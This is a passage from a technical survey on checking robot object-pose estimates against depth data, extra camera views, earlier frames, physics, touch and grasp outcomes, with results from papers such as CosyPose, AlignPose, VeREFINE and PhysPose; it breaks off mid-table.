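The fit test compares the measured points with the model but does not check the space in front of and around them. If a depth camera sees only the front face of a box 60 mm thick, and the estimate puts the box 60 mm too close, the back of the model coincides with the measured surface and the pose passes the fit test with zero residual. The pose is impossible, because the front of the box would have blocked the camera's view of the points it measured. The depth comparison from the previous section would show a difference of 60 mm at every pixel.

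C-3PO rejects this pose only because it rejects every pose of a box with only one visible face, even a correct one. Talak and colleagues argue that the points on one side of a box cannot determine its pose, which is true if the points are the only evidence. But if the camera also sees the background all around the face, the face's length and width usually show which side of the box it is, and the rest of the box must extend away from the camera. A test that also used the empty space around the face could certify some of the poses that C-3PO rejects.

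### The ensemble extension

Talak and Carlone, with other colleagues, addressed imperfect masks in *A Correct-and-Certify Approach to Self-Supervise Object Pose Estimators via Ensemble Self-Training* (Shi, Talak and colleagues, 2023). They found stray background points even with YCB-V's hand-annotated masks. Their new corrector limits the influence of such points by capping each point's contribution to the misfit once its distance from the model exceeds 10% of the object's diameter.

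They also relaxed the fit test. Instead of every point, only 90% of the measured points must lie within the limit. A second test projects the model into the image and checks how much of the object's mask it covers:

|M ∩ M′| / |M| > 1 − ε₂,

where M is the mask and M′ the area of the rendered model. Dividing by the area of the mask alone means that the hidden parts of the object do not count against the pose. The limits were very loose, which the researchers attribute to inaccurate masks. Under this formula, the values they list for 10 of the 21 YCB-V objects require the model to cover only 5% of the mask.

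Ignoring a tenth of the points removes stray measurements, but it can also remove the evidence that determines the pose. If the mug's handle is visible and supplies 8% of the measured points, a pose with the handle on the wrong side still has 92% of the points near the model. The model in that pose also covers most of the mask, so the pose passes both tests, although the original C-3PO test would reject it.

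Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee, because the masks are noisy and there is no test for degenerate input. They use the tests to train two estimators together, one for colour images and one for point clouds. When a pose from either estimator passes, both learn from it. This helps an estimator that initially produces few acceptable poses, but it also means that both learn from any wrong pose that passes.

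After training, 70% of the combined system's outputs on YCB-V passed, compared with 67% from the point-cloud estimator and 28% from the colour estimator. The paper counts poses with an ADD-S below 5% of the diameter as correct. Results for three of the T-LESS objects show how much the tests helped:

| T-LESS object | Correct, all poses | Correct, tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 85% |
| 13 | 43% | 79% |
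| 26 | 53% | 100% |

The tests removed many bad poses, but about one in five accepted poses for object 13 was still wrong. The conditions were also favourable, because the system had trained on the test images, though without their pose labels, and it received the masks supplied with the data sets.

### Later work

Two papers from 2024 extend the fit test to other kinds of data. *Test-Time Certifiable Self-Supervision to Bridge the Sim2Real Gap* (Jawaid, Talak and colleagues, 2024) applies it to satellites seen by an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness. The test projects the 3D model into the image and requires nearly all of the bright pixels to lie within a set distance of a projected model point. This limit starts at 100 pixels and shrinks by 2.5% after each round of training, to about 62 pixels in the twentieth and last round. The test again checks only whether the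 data lie near the model, not the reverse. A pose that puts the satellite much too close can therefore pass, because its enlarged projection can cover all the bright pixels.

*CRISP* (Shi, Talak and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement for an exact 3D model. Its network estimates the object's shape along with its pose, and a corrector adjusts both to fit the depth data. The first premise then becomes that the network can represent the real object's shape. But allowing the shape to change can let more poses fit, which makes the third premise harder to satisfy. *CRISP* limits this freedom by allowing only mixtures of shapes from its training set, because the network produces implausible objects outside that range.

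SLUE, which encloses a set of poses in an ellipsoid, addresses the third premise more directly. It computes a bound on how far apart the possible poses can be, so nobody has to choose keypoint subsets by hand. However, the bound covers the poses compatible with the keypoint regions in a colour image, not all poses that fit the measured surface. Shaikewitz and colleagues state that it does not capture object symmetry. The ellipsoid, like the pose set it encloses, can therefore be small and still surround only the flipped pose of the glue bottle.

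## Checking against other views, other cameras and earlier frames

If the glue bottle's embossed letters face away from the camera, the correct pose and the flipped one fit the image equally well, but a second camera behind the bottle can see the letters. A second image, from another camera or from the same camera after it moves, can therefore expose an error that is undetectable in the first.

### Comparing two estimates

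Each camera gives the object's pose in its own coordinates, so the first step is to express both poses in the frame of the robot's base:

T₁ = T(base←camera 1) · T(camera 1←object)

T₂ = T(base←camera 2) · T(camera 2←object)

Without any errors, T₁ and T₂ would be equal. Real estimates always differ a little, so the check compares the difference with the expected noise. Let δ be the difference between the two positions, and let the matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe the noise in each estimate. If the errors are independent, their variances add up, and the squared Mahalanobis distance is

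D² = δᵀ (Σ₁ + Σ₂)⁻¹ δ.

When the noise along each axis is independent, D² is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the variance of that difference. Suppose the positions differ by 12, 2 and 1 mm along the three axes, and the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 3 mm per axis. The variance of the difference is then 9 + 9 = 18 mm² per axis, and D² = (144 + 4 + 1) / 18 = 8.3.

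If both estimates are good and the noise is Gaussian, D² follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, so it exceeds 7.8 in 5% of cases and 11.3 in 1% of cases. Engineers call checking D² against such a limit a gating test. The two estimates fail the test with a limit of 7.8 but pass with a limit of 11.3. The lower limit catches more bad poses but rejects one good pair in 20.

The test detects only errors that are large compared with the noise. If one of the two estimates has an extra error of 5 mm, the 5% limit catches it 14% of the time. The detection rate rises to 65% for an extra error of 12 mm and 90% for 16 mm. Agreement between two such estimates therefore can't confirm that a pose is within 5 mm.

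The noise also depends on direction. If the 12 mm difference lies along the first camera's line of sight, where its depth noise is 10 mm, the variance along that axis is 100 + 9 = 109 mm². D² drops to 1.6, and the same difference no longer justifies an alarm.

Comparing orientations adds three numbers, which describe the rotation from one estimate to the other. With six numbers in total, the 5% limit is 12.6. Symmetrical objects need an extra step, because two correct poses of a plain can may differ by 90 degrees about its axis. Labbé, Carpentier and colleagues (2020), in *CosyPose*, use the distance

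D(T₁, T₂) = min_S (1/m) Σₓ ‖T₁Sx − T₂x‖,

where x runs over m points on the model and S over all the movements that leave the object's appearance unchanged. For an axis of symmetry, they try 64 angles. Someone has to list the symmetries first, and if that list treats the front and back of the glue bottle as equal, the comparison can't detect a flip.

### What a second viewpoint adds

In the earlier single-image example, a sideways error of 1 cm moved a point by 10 pixels and a depth error of 1 cm moved it by 0.8 pixels. If a second camera views the object from the same distance but at a right angle to the first, the first camera's depth error is a sideways error for the second and moves the point by about 10 pixels in the second image. If the viewing directions differ by an angle θ, the sideways part is sin θ times the depth error. For a 1 cm depth error, this is 5 mm at 30 degrees but only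 1.7 mm at 10 degrees.

*AlignPose* shows that a pose can look accurate in one view and still be wrong in space. On IPD, a data set of industrial parts, single-view poses scored 47.3% average precision when error was measured as displacement in the image, but 15.5% when it was measured as displacement in space. On another industrial data set, poses that looked accurate in the camera's own image were clearly misaligned when the researchers projected them into three other views.

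A system can either compute a second pose from the second image and apply the gating test, or project the first pose into the second image and compare outlines or features there. Projection needs no second estimate, so it avoids that estimate's depth noise. It also checks the first pose against an image that was not used to estimate it.

A wide angle between the cameras also helps expose some errors that both estimates share. If a box is 5% smaller than its 3D model, two cameras one metre away each place it about 50 mm too far along their own line of sight. The two estimated positions are 71 mm apart if the cameras' viewing directions differ by 90 degrees, but only 9 mm apart if they differ by 10 degrees.

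### Fusing views can hide a disagreement

Many multi-camera systems fuse the cameras' pose estimates into one. If one camera's estimate is right and the other's is 40 mm off, their average is 20 mm off and hides the disagreement. Comparing the two estimates first would reveal the 40 mm difference, but not which one is wrong. With three cameras, the estimate that disagrees with the other two is usually the wrong one, unless those two share an error.

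Fusion can also give some views more weight than others. *Dex-One2Many* (2026), which trains robot hands from a single video of a person, fuses poses from two depth cameras and gives less weight to views that fit the depth data poorly. In the 40 mm example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give an error of 4 mm if the good estimate got the larger weight, but 36 mm if the bad one did.

Commercial software doesn't always report disagreement between camera views. Intrinsic's robotics documentation for *estimate_pose_multi_view*, a function that estimates poses from two to four cameras, recommends three cameras in a triangle. It lists errors for passing only one camera, choosing the wrong type of estimator and finding too few objects, but none for views that contradict one another.

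Collet and Srinivasa's system, described in *Efficient Multi-View Object Recognition and Full Pose Estimation* (2010), both compares and fuses views. It estimates poses in each image separately, moves them into a common frame and groups those that lie close together. It requires at least two views to support a pose, then recomputes the pose from the matched image points of all the views at once. Collet and Srinivasa tested it with three cameras about 10 cm apart, on 4,050 images of five household objects.

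| Method | Position error | Rotation error | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single view | 1.45 cm | 6.3° | 2.78% |
| Averaging the single-view poses | 1.36 cm | 8.1° | 0% |
| Grouping, then joint refinement | 0.47 cm | 5.7° | 0% |

Averaging removed the false positives but hardly improved the position estimates, and it made the rotation estimates worse. With joint refinement, a robot grasped 98 of 100 objects from cluttered tables. The gain in position accuracy is notable because the cameras are so close together that their viewing directions differ by only about 6 degrees at one metre.

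Collet and Srinivasa also changed the size of the 3D models. With models 5% too large, the position error was 4.7% of the distance for single views, 4.4% for averaging and 1.3% for joint refinement. Averaging barely helps because all three cameras place the object too far away in nearly the same direction. Joint refinement looks for one position that fits all the images, so the small differences in viewing direction largely correct the distance. This helps the robot grasp the object, but the fused pose contains no sign that the model is the wrong size. To detect that, a system would have to record how much the single-view poses disagreed before refinement.

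### Removing poses that no other view confirms

CosyPose can compare views even when the camera positions are unknown. It first estimates a pose for every object it finds in each image. For two images, it then picks two objects that seem to appear in both and computes how the cameras must be placed for these matches to be right. It needs two objects because a single symmetrical one would leave the placement ambiguous. CosyPose then counts the objects whose two poses are less than 2 cm apart under this placement, repeats the process with other pairs of objects and keeps the placement with the most matches. It rejects any placement with fewer than three matches.

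CosyPose drops poses that no other view confirms and adjusts the remaining poses together with the camera positions to reduce the reprojection error. This adjustment lowered the average ADD-S of the matched objects from 6.4 to 5.1 mm on YCB-V and from 4.4 to 3.2 mm on T-LESS. On T-LESS, average precision rose from 55.0% with one view to 61.6% with four and 69.0% with eight. The precision scores combine the effects of confirmation and adjustment, so they don't show how many bad poses confirmation alone would catch.

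To avoid losing benchmark points for missing objects, Labbé and colleagues put the unconfirmed poses back into the output for the evaluation, with lower confidence than all the confirmed ones. A robot can instead take another image when a pose is unconfirmed.

Inferring the camera positions from the objects weakens the check. If an error shifts every object in one image 1 cm to the right, CosyPose can shift the inferred camera position to match, and all the poses still agree. If the camera positions were known independently, the same error would appear as a 1 cm disagreement for every object, and a single object would be enough for a comparison.

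The fixed 2 cm limit can reject good poses too. Single-view pose estimates of thin metal cutlery, for example, often have large depth errors, so two useful starting poses may be more than 2 cm apart. According to *AlignPose*, CosyPose often fails to refine a pose because it finds no matching estimate in another view.

### AlignPose

*AlignPose* keeps an object even if only one view provides a usable pose. It assumes the camera positions are known and moves all the poses into a common frame. If the boxes around two poses overlap with an IoU above 0.4, it keeps only the pose with the higher confidence score. It then adjusts each remaining pose until features of the rendered object match the image features from all the cameras at once. This takes about 0.56 seconds per object.

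The table gives average precision. The single-view poses come from the estimator Co-op for T-LESS, and for the three industrial data sets they come from FoundPose and are refined with a second network. CosyPose used the known camera positions in this comparison.

| Data set | Single view | CosyPose refinement | Feature alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-LESS | 68.9% | 78.9% | 92.4% |
| IPD | 31.4% | 36.7% | 79.8% |
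| XYZ-IBD | 32.5% | 52.4% | 66.5% |
| ITODD-MV | 41.2% | 54.5% | 76.8% |

Pooling the poses from four views lowered average precision on T-LESS from 68.9% to 48.6%, because many objects had several redundant or conflicting poses. Removing overlapping poses raised it to 80.2%, and refinement raised it to a final 92.4%. But removing a pose also removes evidence that the estimates disagree. For a cube 100 mm wide, the overlap rule treats two estimates up to 43 mm apart along one edge as duplicates and keeps only the more confident one.

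The final confidence score can also hide a disagreement between views, because it averages the fit over all of them. If three views score 0.95 and the fourth 0.40, the average is 0.81. When the researchers used the lowest score instead, average precision fell by one point on T-LESS and 0.6 points on YCB-V. That loss may be acceptable for a robot that must avoid bad grasps, although an object hidden from one camera would then cause a false alarm.

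The lowest score might also expose one of the method's known failures. In the cutlery example described earlier, the pose looks right in the first image but has a large depth error. In the second image, the projected model doesn't overlap the cutlery at all, so *AlignPose* has no nearby features to follow and can't correct the pose. The mismatch in that image is still obvious.

Its failures with the partly hidden bleach bottle and the cup were harder to detect because no camera had a view that clearly contradicted the wrong pose. Extra cameras help little if they all have similar viewing angles, as they did with the bottle. Pose estimates from different cameras can also share errors if they rely on the same network or 3D model.

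### Comparing a pose with earlier frames

A camera mounted on a robot arm can capture many views over time, and the joint angles give the camera's position for each one. In *Temporally Consistent Object 6D Pose Estimation for Robot Control*, Zorina, Priban and colleagues (2024) use these views to stabilize an arm that follows a moving object. If the estimated pose suddenly jumps by 10 cm or flips by 180 degrees, the controller may command a large torque and move the arm dangerously.

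Their method uses a factor graph, which represents an estimation problem as unknown quantities linked by residuals. The unknowns are the poses of the camera and the objects at each moment. The solver looks for the poses that minimize

Σ‖r_camera‖² + Σ‖r_object‖² + Σ‖r_motion‖²

over the last 30 frames, or one second. The three residuals measure

- how far the camera's pose is from the one given by the joint angles,
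- how far the object's pose is from CosyPose's estimate for that image, and
- how far the object's movement is from the one predicted by a motion model.

As in the gating test, the solver scales each residual by its expected noise. The noise model for object positions allows more error along the line of sight than across it, and less error when more of the object's pixels are visible. Ignoring the direction of the error lowered average recall on HOPE-Video, a data set of household objects, from 57.1% to 53.1%, while ignoring the number of visible pixels lowered it only to 57.0%.

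One motion model assumes that the object stays where it is, and the other assumes that its velocity stays constant. When an image yields no estimate, the model predicts the pose, and the pose estimate becomes more uncertain. This lets the robot keep following an object that is briefly hidden behind something else. Because the prediction includes no new measurement, it can be wrong if someone moves the object while it is hidden.

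To reject outliers, the system compares each new estimate with the existing tracks for that type of object and finds the closest by Mahalanobis distance. If the estimate is within 100 mm and 10 degrees of that track, the system adds it. Otherwise it starts a new track. The robot receives only tracks with low uncertainty, and if two tracks of the same type are very close together, it receives only the more certain one. A single flipped pose therefore starts a separate track and doesn't disturb the main one.

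Zorina and colleagues tested the system with settings that favour precision. The first two data sets in the table show stationary objects, and the third shows simulated moving objects with added blur and occlusion. Each cell gives recall, then precision.

| Data set | Single frames | Last 3 frames | Last 30 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOPE-Video | 39%, 57% | 40%, 59% | 43%, 65% |
| YCB-V | 81%, 72% | 81%, 72% | 81%, 80% |
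| Simulated motion | 44%, 66% | 40%, 71% | 41%, 79% |

Using the longer history helped more than using the last three frames, but for moving objects, precision improved while recall fell slightly. In a separate trial, a robot arm followed a cracker box while a sheet of paper covered it. CosyPose gave the wrong orientation when only part of the box was visible, but the filtered pose remained stable.

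Comparing frames does not catch a pose error that stays the same. If CosyPose flips the glue bottle in every frame, the estimates agree with one another and with a motion model for a stationary object. If it flips the bottle in most frames, the few correct estimates look like outliers. Averaging thirty estimates with independent errors of 3 mm would reduce the error to about 0.5 mm, but errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent because the images are so similar. An uncertainty computed as if they were independent can be far too small.

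Moving the camera makes the check stronger. If an estimator always places a stationary part 20 mm too far away, the computed position changes as the camera moves around the part, because the error points along the current line of sight. A camera that stays still, or only moves straight towards the part, produces no such change.

### Errors in camera calibration

Comparing views also depends on knowing where the cameras are. Engineers usually find a camera's pose relative to the robot through hand-eye calibration. They take images of a checkerboard with the arm in several known positions, then compute the camera pose that best fits the images. If the computed camera direction is off by 0.5 degrees, an object 0.8 m away appears about 7 mm from its true position in the robot's frame.

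The camera's own data can't reveal this error, because the object's pose relative to the camera is still correct and all the residuals stay the same.

A second, separately calibrated camera would give a position 7 mm away. With the 3 mm noise from the earlier example, D² is 49/18, or 2.7, well within the limit. But the calibration error remains while the noise changes from one object to the next. Over 20 objects at a similar distance, the variance of the average difference falls to 18/20 = 0.9 mm² per axis. If the average difference is still 7 mm, D² is 54. A system can detect a small calibration error by recording the differences and their directions, even if every individual pair passes.

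Comparing pose estimates from two cameras doesn't show which camera is wrong. It also misses the error if someone knocks a mount that holds both cameras, because both estimates shift together. The system then needs a reference independent of the cameras.

### Robot consistency

The known movement of the robot arm can provide this reference. In *Towards Co-Evaluation of Cameras, HDR, and Algorithms for Industrial-Grade 6DoF Pose Estimation* (2024), Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues use it in a method called robot consistency. They fix a part rigidly to the gripper, move the arm to many positions and estimate the part's pose in each one. They then use the camera calibration and the arm's recorded position to convert each estimate to the gripper's frame.

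The part can't move in the gripper, so its pose relative to the gripper should be the same every time. The researchers average the estimated poses and use the average, together with the arm's recorded positions, to predict where the part should have been in each image. The error is the difference between this prediction and the estimate for that image. They measure it by the largest displacement of any vertex of the part's 3D model, because an insertion can fail if even one point on the part is too far out of place.

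The method needs many arm positions because it compares each estimate with an average that includes that estimate. If the errors are independent, the method would understate the typical error by about 29% with two positions and by less than 2% with 30.

The arm's relative movements are accurate to within 0.1 mm, while hand-labelled poses are often off by several millimetres. Kalra and colleagues tested the method on simulated images, for which they knew the true poses. For each of 24 keypoint models, they compared the measured error with the true error. The two differed by an average of 0.13 mm when they used robot consistency and 0.47 mm when they used labels with an error of 1 mm.

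The researchers then built IPD, the Industrial Plenoptic Dataset, which contains 20 parts in 2,300 scenes. Thirteen cameras recorded the scenes from 1.5 to 2 m away under three kinds of lighting. The researchers consider a pose acceptable for industrial use if the largest displacement is below 3 mm, and they want 99% recall. In room light, the best group of colour cameras had a median error of 2.6 mm and a recall of 83%, compared with 5.7 mm and 63% for a structured-light depth camera. For one dark, reflective part, a float, recall was 95% with the colour cameras and 6% with the depth camera. Five of the parts had a median error above 3 mm even with the best cameras, and all five were thin, small, or dark and reflective.

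The robot consistency check can miss an error that turns with the part. If the estimator flips the glue bottle in every image, the computed pose relative to the gripper is wrong but constant, so the average includes the flip and the measured error is zero. For IPD, the researchers also check estimates against reference poses. These come from grouping the best estimator's own results, but the researchers inspect them by hand and could notice a flip.

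An error that stays fixed relative to the camera is easier to expose, provided the arm turns the part enough. Kalra and colleagues prove that such a translation error averages out if the camera's viewpoints cover all directions around the part evenly. In IPD, the arm makes full turns about one axis but tilts at most 30 degrees about the other two. If a camera looked along the axis of the full turns, most of a constant depth error would remain in the average and go unnoticed.

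The proof also leaves out errors in the robot and its calibration, but some calibration errors still show up in the result. If the camera's direction is off by 0.5 degrees, a 1 m sideways movement of the arm appears rotated by the same angle, and its end point is off by almost 9 mm. The result then combines the estimator's errors with the calibration errors. This makes it harder to judge the estimator alone, but the gripper's accuracy depends on the combined error.

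## Checking against physics, touch and the outcome of the grasp

A carton resting on a table cannot be 10 mm above the surface or 10 mm below it, so a pose estimate that puts it there is wrong. Physical checks like this need no additional image, so they can catch errors that all the cameras share. Once the robot touches the object, its finger positions and forces give more evidence about the pose, and after the grasp the robot can check whether the task succeeded.

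### Overlap, floating and stability

Bauer, Patten and Vincze (2022), in *Visual and Physical Plausibility of Object Poses for Robotic Scene Understanding*, define three tests for objects at rest. The software samples points on the surface of the 3D model in its estimated pose. For each point x it computes δ(x), the distance to the nearest surface in the rest of the scene, which is negative if x lies inside another object or the table. With a small slack ε, the object is

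- intersecting if δ(x) < −ε for at least one point,
- floating if no point has |δ(x)| < ε, and
- unstable if its centre of mass is not above its support polygon.

The points with |δ(x)| < ε are the contact points, and the support polygon is the smallest convex shape that encloses them when seen from above. Only contacts with an upward-facing surface count, because a box that touches the side of its neighbour doesn't rest on it.

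Suppose a box is 100 mm wide and 200 mm high, and ε is 2 mm. If the estimate tilts the box by 3 degrees about one lower edge, only a strip 38 mm wide is close enough to the table to count as contact. The centre of mass is 45 mm from the edge, beyond the strip, so the pose fails the stability test. At 2 degrees the strip is 57 mm wide and the centre of mass is 46 mm from the edge, so the pose passes.

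On a flat table, these tests constrain the object's height and its two tilt angles, but not its position on the table or its rotation about the vertical axis. An estimate that is 40 mm off to the side therefore passes if no other object is in the way. The height check can still reveal depth errors that are barely visible in a single image. If the camera looks down at 45 degrees, an estimate 10 mm too far along the line of sight puts the object 7 mm into the table.

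### Running the estimated scene in a simulator

A system can load the estimated poses into a physics simulator and let gravity act, instead of computing contacts. If the real scene is at rest, a correct copy should stay at rest. In practice every object moves slightly, because the 3D models, masses and friction values are approximate. Bauer and colleagues therefore measure how far each object moves rather than whether it moves.

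*Support2Sim*, a system that builds simulated copies of photographed scenes, uses such a measure. *Support2Sim* (2026) takes the largest change in position, m, and in orientation, θ, for each object during the last second of a short simulation. The score for the scene is

max over all objects of max( m / 2 mm, θ / 3° ).

An object that shifts by 1 mm and turns by 6 degrees gives a score of 2. A box that topples early and then lies still would score almost zero, so measuring motion only in the last second is not enough to verify a pose. *Support2Sim* also penalizes intended supports that carry no load and compares the objects with their masks in the photograph. A pose check could compare each object's final pose with its estimated pose.

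When objects overlap, the simulator pushes them apart, and the impulse can scatter the whole scene, including objects whose poses were right. Bauer and colleagues limit this by simulating a few steps at a time and resetting all velocities to zero in between.

### VeREFINE

*VeREFINE* (Bauer, Patten and Vincze, 2019), an earlier method by the same researchers, alternates between short simulations and single steps of a refinement method such as ICP. It keeps only the orientation from each simulation, because large simulated movements made the refinement lose track of the object. After every step, it scores the pose against the depth image, much as *SporeAgent* does. It outputs the pose with the best score, so a simulation that goes wrong can't replace a better pose found earlier.

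When there are several candidate poses, VeREFINE next refines the one with the highest value of

μⱼ + c · √(ln p / nⱼ),

where μⱼ is the average score of candidate j, nⱼ the number of times the system has refined it, p the total number of refinements so far and c a constant. The first term favours candidates that fit well, and the second favours those that have had few refinements.

On LINEMOD, with starting poses from a neural network, simulation raised average recall from 75.0% to 77.6%, and also using the fit score to select the result raised it to 82.1%. But simulation can make a good pose worse. With more accurate starting poses from a classical method, simulation without the score lowered recall from 88.7% to 87.4%.

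Bauer and colleagues also had a mobile robot attempt 50 grasps with each method, ten for each of five objects. The robot acted only if its planner found a grasp free of collisions with a 3D map of the surroundings.

| Method | Grasps planned | Successful | Failed after planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement only | 35 | 31 | 4 |
| Earlier method, simulation after refinement | 39 | 27 | 12 |
| VeREFINE | 45 | 43 | 2 |

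Most of VeREFINE's gain over refinement alone came from attempts in which the planner would otherwise have found no grasp. Those failures were not silent, since the robot never moved. VeREFINE had two failed grasps and refinement alone had four, a difference too small to show that VeREFINE reduced silent errors. The earlier simulation method also used physics to improve the poses, but it led to more failed grasps than refinement alone.

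### PhysPose

A more recent method needs only a colour image and a 3D description of the surroundings. Malenickýn, Cífka and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPose*, adjust the poses of all the objects together to minimize

Σ ( P + w₁C + w₂G ).

P grows as an object moves away from its image-based estimate, but more slowly along the line of sight, where that estimate is least certain. C is the average depth of the object's overlaps with other objects, and G is the average gap between the object and the fixed surface below it. The method leaves out G for an object that touches another one, because the other object may be supporting it. The weights w₁ and w₂ balance the three terms.

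The table gives average recall on YCB-V for starting poses from two estimators, MegaPose and FoundPose.

| How the system located the table | MegaPose | FoundPose |
|---|---|---|
| No physical correction | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| From one image | 59.7% | 65.8% |
| From two images | 65.0% | 71.5% |
| Known in advance | 70.6% | 77.4% |

Correcting MegaPose's poses with a known table raised recall from 59.7% to 73.0% when error was measured in space, but only from 72.8% to 73.5% when it was measured in the image. The correction therefore mainly improved depth. A poorly located table made the poses worse than no correction. A plausibility test would have the same weakness, because if the table in the model is 10 mm too high, every correct pose appears to intersect it.

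Physical rules also need to be combined with evidence from the image. On a tenth of the data set, removing P lowered recall from 69.1% to 54.0%, which was below the 61.1% for the uncorrected poses.

Malenickýn and colleagues tested grasping on three objects, with five attempts each. They placed the grasp points only about 5 mm below the objects' surfaces so that success would depend on accurate poses. The robot succeeded in 3 of 15 attempts with the original poses and 12 of 15 with the corrected ones.

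Such corrections, like fusing several camera views, can erase the evidence of an error. If an estimate puts a box 30 mm inside the table and PhysPose lifts it out, the final pose passes the overlap test, so a system that needs alarms has to record the 30 mm correction. The correction can also spread errors between objects. A falsely detected object can push a real one aside, and if the detector misses a supporting object, whatever stands on it may fall during the optimization.

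### Leaning, held and soft objects

A thin board leaning against a smooth wall at 60 degrees to the table stays up if its coefficient of friction with the table is at least 0.29. The polygon test rejects this correct pose because it ignores the wall, which doesn't face upwards, and the centre of mass is not above the board's lower edge. Counting the wall contact would fix this, but the test would then also accept a tilted box that merely touches its neighbour. A simulator can handle both cases if its friction coefficient is right, but at 0.2 the simulated board slides down.

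An object in a robot's hand can't overlap the fingers, whose positions can be calculated from the hand's joint angles. Zeybek, Newbury and colleagues (2026) use this rule with colour, depth and touch data to refine pose estimates in *Geometrically Plausible Object Pose Refinement using Differentiable Simulation*. They tested the method only in simulation, on nine household objects held by a four-fingered hand with 368 touch sensors.

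| Pose | Position error | Rotation error | Overlap with the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial estimate | 6.5 mm | 7.0° | 2.36 cm³ |
| Physics only | 7.8 mm | 7.6° | 0.62 cm³ |
| All data combined | 6.2 mm | 6.7° | 0.76 cm³ |

The "physics only" version changed the pose using physics alone but kept the intermediate result that best matched the image. It removed about three quarters of the overlap and made the pose slightly less accurate. Even the full method cut the overlap by two thirds while barely reducing the pose error. A large overlap is good evidence that something is wrong, but a small one is only weak evidence that the pose is accurate. The method is also too slow to check a pose before each movement, since Zeybek and colleagues report that its standard 400 steps take about a minute.

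Soft objects can also fail these checks when the estimated pose is correct. When fingers squeeze a sponge, they sink into the space that its undeformed 3D model occupies, so the model overlaps them even in the correct pose. A bag of rice has a different shape each time it lands. Increasing the slack ε avoids some of these false alarms but lets through larger errors for rigid objects. *SporeAgent* explicitly assumes that scenes are static and rigid.

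### Wrong poses that are stable

Some wrong poses satisfy every physical rule. To find an object's possible resting poses, Bauer and colleagues drop its 3D model onto a simulated plane from random orientations and group the results. A carton can rest on any of its six faces, and it is stable on each one at any rotation about the vertical axis. The glue bottle is likewise just as stable with its letters facing backwards.

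This is why Bauer and colleagues use the depth image to choose among the resting poses. The list of poses also depends on the 3D model of the object. On LM-O, recall fell from 51.5% to 48.3% when they computed the poses from models simplified to 70 faces instead of 704.

### What contact can confirm or refute

If an estimated pose puts a carton's side 200 mm along a finger's path, the finger should meet resistance there. Contact at 185 mm, or none by 215 mm, refutes the pose if the robot's position error is much smaller than 15 mm. Contact at 200 mm confirms only that some surface is there. The finger would feel the same resistance if the carton had slid parallel to that side, so a contact with a flat face tests only one of the six numbers that define a pose. Six contacts can fix the pose of a box if three are on one face, two on a second and one on a third, provided the robot knows which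 face each contact touched.

A touch sensor that measures the shape of the contact area can reveal more. *Tac2Pose* (2022) compares this shape with shapes simulated from the object's 3D model in many poses and computes a probability for each pose. A corner or a handle leaves a distinctive shape, but the middle of a flat face leaves much the same shape in many positions.

The difference between the expected and measured gripper opening is another residual. If the fingers should close on the 60 mm side of a carton but stop 90 mm apart, they are probably holding its longer side. If they close completely, they have missed it. An opening of 60 mm is weaker evidence that the pose estimate was correct, because the fingers may have pushed a misaligned carton straight as they closed.

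Weight mainly tests whether the robot is holding the right object. A force sensor in the wrist should measure 4.9 N for a 500 g part, and a reading of twice that suggests the robot has picked up a second part. The torque on the wrist also gives some information about the pose. If the robot holds this part 20 mm from its expected balance point, the torque changes by about 0.1 N·m.

When a robot inserts a peg into a hole, the force should stay low until the peg reaches its full depth. A sharp rise at the entrance suggests that the peg has hit the surface beside the hole. A low force doesn't prove that the estimated orientation is correct, however, because a square peg turned by 90 degrees goes in just as easily.

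### Recovering a grasp by touch

In *DA-GRD*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot could use touch to detect and correct a grasp based on an outdated image. Software chose a grasp from a camera image of an object. The researchers then moved the object without signalling the move to the robot or giving it any further images. In the simulated tests, they shifted the object by up to 50 mm along each of two axes and turned it by up to 45 degrees.

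The robot first tried the original grasp. If that failed, it represented the object's possible new positions and rotations on the table as 256 weighted hypotheses, then probed with its fingers, sideways or from above. After a miss, the software ruled out every hypothesis that put the object in the fingers' path. After a hit, it kept only hypotheses that put part of the object's remembered surface at the contact point and agreed with all earlier probes.

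The robot stopped probing when a single grasp suited most of the remaining hypotheses. The software measured this as

C(a) = Σ wᵢ · S(a, Gᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of hypothesis i, Gᵢ the grasp that would be right if it were true, and S is 1 if grasp a is close enough to Gᵢ and 0 otherwise. "Close enough" included limits of 10 mm and 10 degrees. In the simulated tests, the robot acted once C reached 0.70.

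| Method | Object lifted | Lifted as intended | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grasp, simulation | 9.1% | 4.9% | 0 |
| Fixed scans, simulation | 63.7% | 49.2% | 15 |
| DA-GRD, simulation | 84.7% | 57.3% | 4.1 |
| DA-GRD, real robot | 71.7% | 38.3% | 4.2 |

The simulated results cover ten objects with 100 trials each, and the real results cover six objects with ten trials each. "As intended" means the grasp was also within the limits around the grasp chosen from the image. The paper reports these rates but not pose errors in millimetres.

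The real robot lifted the object in 43 of 60 trials, but only 23 of those lifts used the intended grasp. A check that detects only whether the gripper lifted something would also have accepted the other 20. Those grasps could be harmless if the robot just has to drop the object into a box, but not if it has to hand over a hammer by the handle.

More probing did not solve this. A version that kept probing until the spread of the hypotheses fell below 4 mm and 5 degrees needed 7.7 probes in simulation, and 57.6% of its trials ended with the intended grasp, almost the same share as before. A small spread shows only that the hypotheses agree, and they can all be wrong. For objects with several levels, such as binoculars, Wang and colleagues found that contacts at different heights could look identical because the software considered only their positions on the table. On the real robot, probes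 also moved objects in ways the software did not model, so probing can itself cause errors in the estimated pose.

### Successes that were failures

Robots often log a task as successful after a simple test, such as whether the gripper closed on something. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) studied false successes, in which this test passes but the task has failed. Bedi simulated a two-armed robot that either passed a cube from one hand to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. Random changes to the object's position, rotation and friction caused some attempts to fail.

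For each task, Bedi kept 500 attempts that the robot had logged as successes. The simulator showed that 238 of the cube transfers and 159 of the insertions had failed. These rates reflect the disturbances and the deliberately simple success test, so they aren't an estimate of how often real robots log false successes.

Two classifiers were then used to detect the failures. One used 39 statistics of the arm joints' velocities. The other used three numbers from the final camera image: the object's horizontal position, its vertical position and the area it covered. The table shows results for 150 test attempts per task, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

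| Task and data | False successes found | True successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
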